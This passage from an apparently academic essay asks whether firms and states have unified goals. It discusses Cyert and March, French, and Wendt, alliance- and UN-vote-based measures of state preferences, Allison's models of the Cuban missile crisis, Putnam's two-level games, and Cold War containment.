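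The coaches may have misjudged the odds, or they may have understood them but feared blame for a failed gamble and not for an ordinary kick. In the second case, they effectively pursued their own goals to the team's detriment. If coaches changed their decisions after seeing the calculation, that would suggest they had made a mistake. If they didn't, they might be protecting their jobs or might not believe the calculation.

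### A firm with several goals

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, who want different things and bargain over what the firm will do. The firm therefore has several goals rather than one. The bargaining produces separate targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, which may conflict. Each target is a level that counts as good enough, so if the profit target is 8 per cent and the firm earns 9, nobody looks for a way to earn 10.

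The firm deals with conflicting targets one at a time. Suppose customers complain about late deliveries and the firm builds up its stock. Six months later, the finance department complains about storage costs, and the firm runs its stock down until deliveries are late again.

In Cyert and March's account, a firm doesn't give its goals the stable weights that the propositional model assumes. How much profit it will give up for market share depends on which target it has just missed. It therefore lacks unity of purpose and can end up with less of both than it could have had, like the diner in Shea's buffet example.

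This theory offers another explanation for uniform prices. A chain that is meeting its profit target may forgo $16 million a year because nobody is looking for extra profit. If so, chains should start to vary their prices after they miss a target, whereas a maximiser would vary them in good years too.

### Whose intentions are they?

The goals in Cyert and March's theory come from bargaining between people. In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can also have intentions of its own, because it has what he called an internal decision structure. This structure has a chart of positions, which shows who may decide what, and rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's. The rules include procedures, such as a board vote, and the corporation's basic policies. French held that if people in the right positions follow the procedures and their decision fits the policies,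 we can truly say the corporation acted for its own reasons.

Suppose three directors vote to buy a smaller rival. One hopes for a bonus, another wants to please the chair, and the third wants to end the meeting. None is trying to increase the firm's profit. But on French's account, the firm bought its rival for profit if its policy is to buy rivals when this would be profitable and the staff recommended the purchase for that reason.

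A decision structure doesn't guarantee consistent intentions, since a board that follows its procedures may still face the discursive dilemma. A policy may also exist only on paper. French's account is more plausible if we require the policy to influence what the staff do, as Amazon's strategy did in Silver's example. The account can then help distinguish mistakes from other goals. If a power company's policy is to earn as much as possible from the auction, and it retrains its traders after a bad year, its low earnings were probably a mistake. If its policy is to keep out of the auction and run its plants steadily, the low earnings probably reflect a different goal.

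### What kind of firm meets which criterion?

Probably no firm maximises profit exactly, but many could have profit as a goal by one criterion or another.

| Kind of firm | Criterion it can meet | Criterion it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop whose owner wants profit and decides everything | Represented goal, in the owner's mind | A goal apart from its members' goals |
| Shop with a mark-up that its trade has long copied | Selected effect, if the mark-up spread because it made money | Represented goal |
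| Power company with skilled traders | Better prediction, and adapting when its bids have different effects | Unity of purpose, if other departments work against the traders |
| Power company that bids too cautiously to trade | Represented goal, if its policy is to seek profit | Better prediction, at least in the auction |
| Coalition that attends to its targets in turn | Several represented goals | Unity of purpose |

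A corporation with a working decision structure can also meet the criterion that the workshop fails, because its policy can guide decisions even when no board member personally cares about that policy.

On the self-maintenance account, a firm's own goal, if it has one, is to stay solvent rather than to earn as much as possible, because a firm can keep going as long as it covers its costs. These goals can conflict. Suppose a bakery makes a small profit every year, but its land is worth more than all the bread it will ever sell. If the owners close the bakery and sell the land, they have maximised their profit, but the bakery has failed at its own goal.

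## Does a state have one set of preferences?

Economists can compare a firm's profit with the most it could have earned. States have no equivalent of profit, so political scientists have to find out what a state wants before they can say that it prefers one treaty to another. Many scholars doubt that a state literally wants anything, since only its officials act.

### Are states people?

*Social Theory of International Politics* (Wendt 1999) contains the best-known defence of the literal view. Someone who said on 21 June 1941 that the German state intended to attack the Soviet Union the next morning would have correctly predicted the behaviour of millions of people. Wendt argues that it would be a miracle if such a useful concept referred to nothing real.

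But false descriptions can be useful too, as when Dennett's electrician told him that lightning wants to find the ground. Anyone who knew that Hitler had ordered the invasion could also have predicted it without attributing anything to the state. In this case Germany resembled the firm that Pettit describes as one powerful person with many helpers.

Wendt's other main argument, which doesn't depend on a single leader, is that a state's interests and foreign policies often stay the same while the members of its government change. If Bob Dole had won the 1996 election, the United States would have had a different government but would still have been the same state. Wendt thinks a state is an agent if its members share an idea of it as a "we", take it for granted that they will cooperate, and have rules that make some people's acts count as the state's. The members don't have to share the state's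 aims, as long as they accept an obligation to act on them.

Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, adds that groups can do things no individual can, such as wage war, so an intention to do them seems to belong to the group. This is less decisive than he suggests, because a president who can't invade a country alone can still intend that the army invade it and give the order. Wendt accepts that states may lack some features of a person, since he thinks they can't be conscious if everything is ultimately physical.

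Alexander Wendt acknowledges that most scholars of international relations treat the state as a useful fiction. Robert Gilpin, for example, wrote that "the state does not really exist". Colin Wight agrees with Wendt that a state is more than its members but thinks that only the members have intentions. In *Agency*, Wight (2009) suggests that scholars rarely examine the assumption that states are agents partly because their field might no longer be a separate discipline without it.

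*Artificial persons and attributed actions* offers a third view, that the sentence "North Korea conducted a nuclear test" identifies the owner of the action, who is responsible for it, rather than the agent who performed it. Similarly, a woman has bought a house if her solicitor signs the contract for her. The theory comes from Hobbes, who thought that even a bridge could act through its overseer. If he was right, a state can be truly said to have done something without this showing that it has goals, because the same can be said of a bridge, which has none.

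*Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, expresses doubt that any real state is the perfect corporate agent he describes. Wendt accepts that states are less unified than people, since one part of a state may not know what another is doing. So even if states can have intentions, we still have to check whether a particular state has a consistent set.

### Utilities from alliances

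In *The War Trap* (1981), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita assumed that a single leader decides whether a state goes to war, and he calculated when a war would be worth starting. If we leave out third parties and expected changes of policy, the value to one state of attacking another is:

EU = P(1 − U) + (1 − P)(U − 1)

P is the attacker's chance of winning, which he estimated from the two states' resources and the distance between them. U is the value the attacker gives to the other state's policies, on a scale where its own policies are worth 1. The attacker gains 1 − U if it wins, because it can replace those policies with its own, and loses the same amount if it is defeated. If P is 0.7 and U is 0.2, the expected value of attacking is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.32.

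The formula simplifies to (2P − 1)(1 − U). Since U is never more than 1, a state that disagrees at all with its opponent gains from attacking whenever it is more likely to win than lose. Its preferences affect only how much it gains, although they can change the decision in the full version, where other states may join either side.

Bueno de Mesquita inferred U from alliances. For each pair of states, he recorded whether they had a defence pact, a non-aggression pact, an entente (a promise to consult) or no alliance. He measured how similar two states' alliances were with Kendall's tau-b, a statistic that runs from −1 to 1, and used the result as U. He found that most states that started wars had a positive expected utility.

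In 1999, Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter objected that tau-b compares only the order in which two states rank the others, not the commitments themselves. They proposed a measure called S, which is 1 when two states' commitments are identical and falls as they differ more. Two invented pairs of states show the difference between the measures. Each state could have alliances with ten others. In the first pair, one state has defence pacts with two countries and the other has only ententes with the same two. In the second pair, each state has one defence pact, with a different country. A defence pact scores 3, a non-aggression pact 2, an entente 1 and no alliance 0.

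| Pair | Tau-b | S | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partners, different commitments | 1 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Different partners, same commitment | −0.11 | 0.60 | −0.11 |

Tau-b treats the first pair as identical, although one state has promised to fight and the other only to talk. But S rates the second pair as fairly similar, although they share no ally, because neither is allied with the other eight countries. Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, therefore corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two states each chose one ally at random from ten countries, they would agree on 82 per cent of the countries on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). These two agree on 80 per cent, so their corrected score is slightly below zero.

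*Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) points out that states form alliances for many reasons, and that a better statistic can't solve this problem. Two states that dislike each other's policies may ally because both fear a third. Germany and the Soviet Union still had a non-aggression pact on the day before the invasion in Wendt's example.

Bueno de Mesquita's formula also averages utilities, which makes sense only if the sizes of the differences between them are meaningful. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived those sizes from an agent's ranking of gambles, but a list of treaties contains no such ranking. Even if a state's alliances correctly show that it prefers France's policies to Spain's, they don't show by how much.

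### Positions from United Nations votes

Members of the United Nations General Assembly vote on many resolutions every year, so their votes provide far more data than their alliances do. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) uses the votes from 1946 to 2012 to place each state on a line for each year. A state's place on the line, called its ideal point, represents its attitude to the US-led international order.

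Models of this kind usually assume that the further an outcome is from a state's ideal point, the lower its utility. If the utility is minus the square of the distance, a state at θ gains the following when a resolution at *a* replaces the status quo at *s*:

u(*a*) − u(*s*) = (θ − *s*)² − (θ − *a*)²

For a state at 0.5, a resolution at 1 and a status quo at −1, the gain is 2.25 − 0.25 = 2. The model adds a random error for everything else that affects the vote. The state will probably vote yes if the total is high, no if it is low, and abstain if it is in between. Researchers know only the votes, so they estimate the positions that best account for them. Bailey and colleagues also assume that a state's position rarely changes much from one year to the next.

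Bailey and colleagues' main improvement was to correct for changes in the agenda. Suppose two states always disagree about nuclear tests and always agree about trade. If one year has ten resolutions on each, they vote the same way half the time. If the next year has four on tests and sixteen on trade, they agree 80 per cent of the time, although neither has changed its views. The correction uses the content of resolutions. When nearly the same resolution comes up again in a later year, it provides a fixed point for comparing the two years. Bailey and colleagues report that their estimates detect changes in foreign policy better than earlier measures and depend less on the agenda.

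One line may not be enough, since a state could side with the United States on trade and against it on Palestine. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, therefore looked for a second dimension. Votes also omit much of what states agree about. *Consensus decisions and similarity measures in international organisations* points out that researchers can observe agreement only when there is a recorded vote. If two states vote the same way on 20 of 40 resolutions, they seem to agree half the time. If the Assembly adopts another 60 without a vote, and we count these as agreement, the figure rises to 80 per cent.

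It is less clear that an ideal point measures a preference. General Assembly resolutions are mostly not binding, so a state can vote for one it does not want carried out, perhaps to follow its regional bloc or repay a favour. Gallop and Minhas say in *A network approach to measuring state preferences* that nobody can observe state preferences and that researchers have to infer them from votes or alliances.

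Dennett would count an ideal point as a real pattern if it summarises many votes in one number and predicts new ones. This could still be only a pattern in how a state's diplomats vote. It would be better evidence of a preference if the ideal point also predicted what the state does when it has something to lose, such as whom it trades with or threatens. Researchers correlate ideal points with trade and military disputes. But even a strong correlation wouldn't show whose preference it was, because the same foreign minister might have decided both the votes and the trade policy.

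### One blockade, three explanations

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy considered bombing or invading the island but chose a naval blockade. Six days after he announced it, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) uses three models to explain the crisis.

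On the first model, the United States was a single actor that compared its options. Doing nothing would have left the missiles in place, and bombing them would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have started a war. A blockade was forceful but left Khrushchev to decide whether to fight, in waters where the American navy was much stronger.

On the second model, the government could choose only from what its organisations were prepared to do. Some advisers wanted to bomb only the missiles, but the Air Force worked from existing plans for a much larger attack and couldn't promise to destroy every missile. According to Allison, it had also classed the missiles as mobile, meaning they might be moved before the bombs fell, although moving them would have taken days. The blockade looked better than an air strike partly because of how the Air Force had prepared.

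The third model explains the blockade as the result of bargaining among officials, much as Cyert and March explained a firm's targets. The military chiefs wanted an air strike. In Allison's account, a coalition that included Defence Secretary Robert McNamara and the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, opposed the strike but could support a blockade.

These explanations can all be partly true, but different observations favour each. If the government was a single actor, its choice should follow from its aims and information, regardless of which officials took part. If routines mattered most, the options should resemble old plans, and orders that departed from those plans should go wrong. If bargaining mattered most, officials' views should reflect their jobs and alliances, and the result should depend on who took part.

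Later archival research did not confirm some of Allison's evidence for routines. He had written that Kennedy ordered the removal of American missiles from Turkey before the crisis and that officials failed to carry out the order. The historian Barton Bernstein found that the archives didn't support this. Later research in the Navy's records also didn't support Allison's suggestion that the Navy had ignored an order to move the blockade closer to Cuba. The Air Force's plans remain reasonable evidence for the second model.

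President Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings, and a transcript published in 1997 weakened the third explanation. Robert Kennedy did not consistently oppose force, and on the first day he wondered aloud about staging an incident as a pretext for an invasion. On 27 October the president was more willing than most of his advisers to trade the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. That evening Robert Kennedy privately promised the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed, and many of the advisers were not told.

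This makes the unitary model look better, because one set of aims seems to have guided the most important choices, but those aims were Kennedy's. "The United States wanted to avoid a war" may explain the blockade well only because it is shorthand for a claim about the president, so the model's success here doesn't support Wendt.

### Bargaining at home and abroad

Most leaders have less freedom to decide than Kennedy had that week. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. A leader bargains with foreign governments and must also get a parliament, a party or the public at home to accept the agreement. Putnam called the set of agreements that these domestic groups would accept a "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

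Suppose two states are dividing the water of a river, and each state's parliament will ratify any treaty that gives its state at least 40 per cent. The first state can then get anything from 40 to 60 per cent. If its parliament instead insists on at least 55, the range shrinks to between 55 and 60, so a stubborn parliament improves the state's terms. If the parliament insists on at least 65, there is no treaty.

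The first state's president might have been happy with 40 per cent of the water. An outsider who saw her hold out for 55 could conclude that her state cared a great deal about water, but the demand came from parliament. If parliament changed its voting rules, the state's apparent preference might change even if no individual's preferences did.

Putnam's main example was the economic summit in Bonn in 1978. West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to let its domestic oil prices rise to the world level. Each policy faced strong opposition at home, but some officials in each government already wanted it and used the foreign pressure to get it through. If we treat West Germany as a single agent, its stimulus looks like a concession, and we miss that some of its own officials got what they wanted.

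### Policies that outlast governments

The best evidence that a goal belongs to a state would be a policy that successive governments pursue, adapting their methods to circumstances. The policy's survival suggests that the goal doesn't depend on particular leaders, and the changes in method suggest that the state isn't just repeating a routine.

Some policies fail this test. In 1984, President Reagan introduced a rule against giving certain American aid to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion. Every Democratic president since has cancelled the rule, and every Republican has kept or restored it. We can predict the policy from the president's party, so saying that the United States wants it adds nothing to the prediction.

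Containment is a much better example of a consistent state preference. From 1947 until the end of the Cold War, American governments of both parties tried to stop the Soviet Union from extending its power, though they used very different means.

| President | Characteristic means |
|---|---|
| Truman | Economic aid to Europe, the NATO alliance, war in Korea |
| Eisenhower | Threat of nuclear retaliation, covert operations |
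| Kennedy and Johnson | Larger conventional forces, war in Vietnam |
| Nixon and Ford | Negotiation with Moscow, better relations with China |
| Carter | Emphasis on human rights, then sanctions and rearmament |
| Reagan | Arms build-up, support for anti-communist rebels, later arms control |

Eisenhower's case is especially informative because his party had campaigned against containment. Its 1952 platform called the policy "negative, futile and immoral", and leading Republicans spoke of liberating Eastern Europe. Yet Eisenhower largely kept the policy after a review in 1953, and he did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956.

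Each president faced the same rival and may have reached the same conclusion independently, just as later judges may follow a precedent because they agree with it. A policy that survived a leader who wanted to change it would be stronger evidence. Carter promised to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea, but generals, officials and Congress resisted, and he suspended the withdrawal in 1979. This suggests that the commitment did not depend on the president's own wishes. But new intelligence had also raised estimates of North Korea's strength, which may have changed his mind. The resistance also came from officials with views of their own, as Allison's third model would predict.

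The claim that the United States wanted to contain Soviet power could also fit almost any policy if both threatening Moscow and negotiating with it count as containment. The claim is informative only if it rules something out, such as leaving Western Europe undefended to save money. No American government did that, although several were under pressure to cut costs, so the claim has some predictive value beyond what we know about each president. It is much less useful for predicting particular decisions, such as whether to fight in Vietnam.

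### Two governments, one seat

Civil war can leave a state without even this much unity. In January 1979, Vietnamese troops drove the Khmer Rouge from Cambodia's capital and installed a new government, which controlled most of the country in the 1980s. The Khmer Rouge and later a coalition that included them kept fighting from the border and kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. Their delegation demanded that Vietnam's troops leave, while the government in the capital depended on those troops to survive.

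"Cambodia wants the Vietnamese to leave" therefore described the people who voted in its name but not the people who governed it. A researcher could still calculate an ideal point for Cambodia from the votes, but it would be little help in predicting how most Cambodian officials behaved. We would predict events better by treating the two sides as separate agents with opposed goals. Wendt draws a similar distinction between control of a territory and recognition by other states. Taiwan controls its territory but has little recognition, while Somalia was still recognized when its government collapsed and lost control of the territory.

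Officials can disagree and still carry out a single decision. After Kennedy chose the blockade, his military chiefs still wanted an air strike, but they accepted that the choice was his, and the Navy sent its ships. In Cambodia, by contrast, neither government could have made the other's army carry out its decisions.
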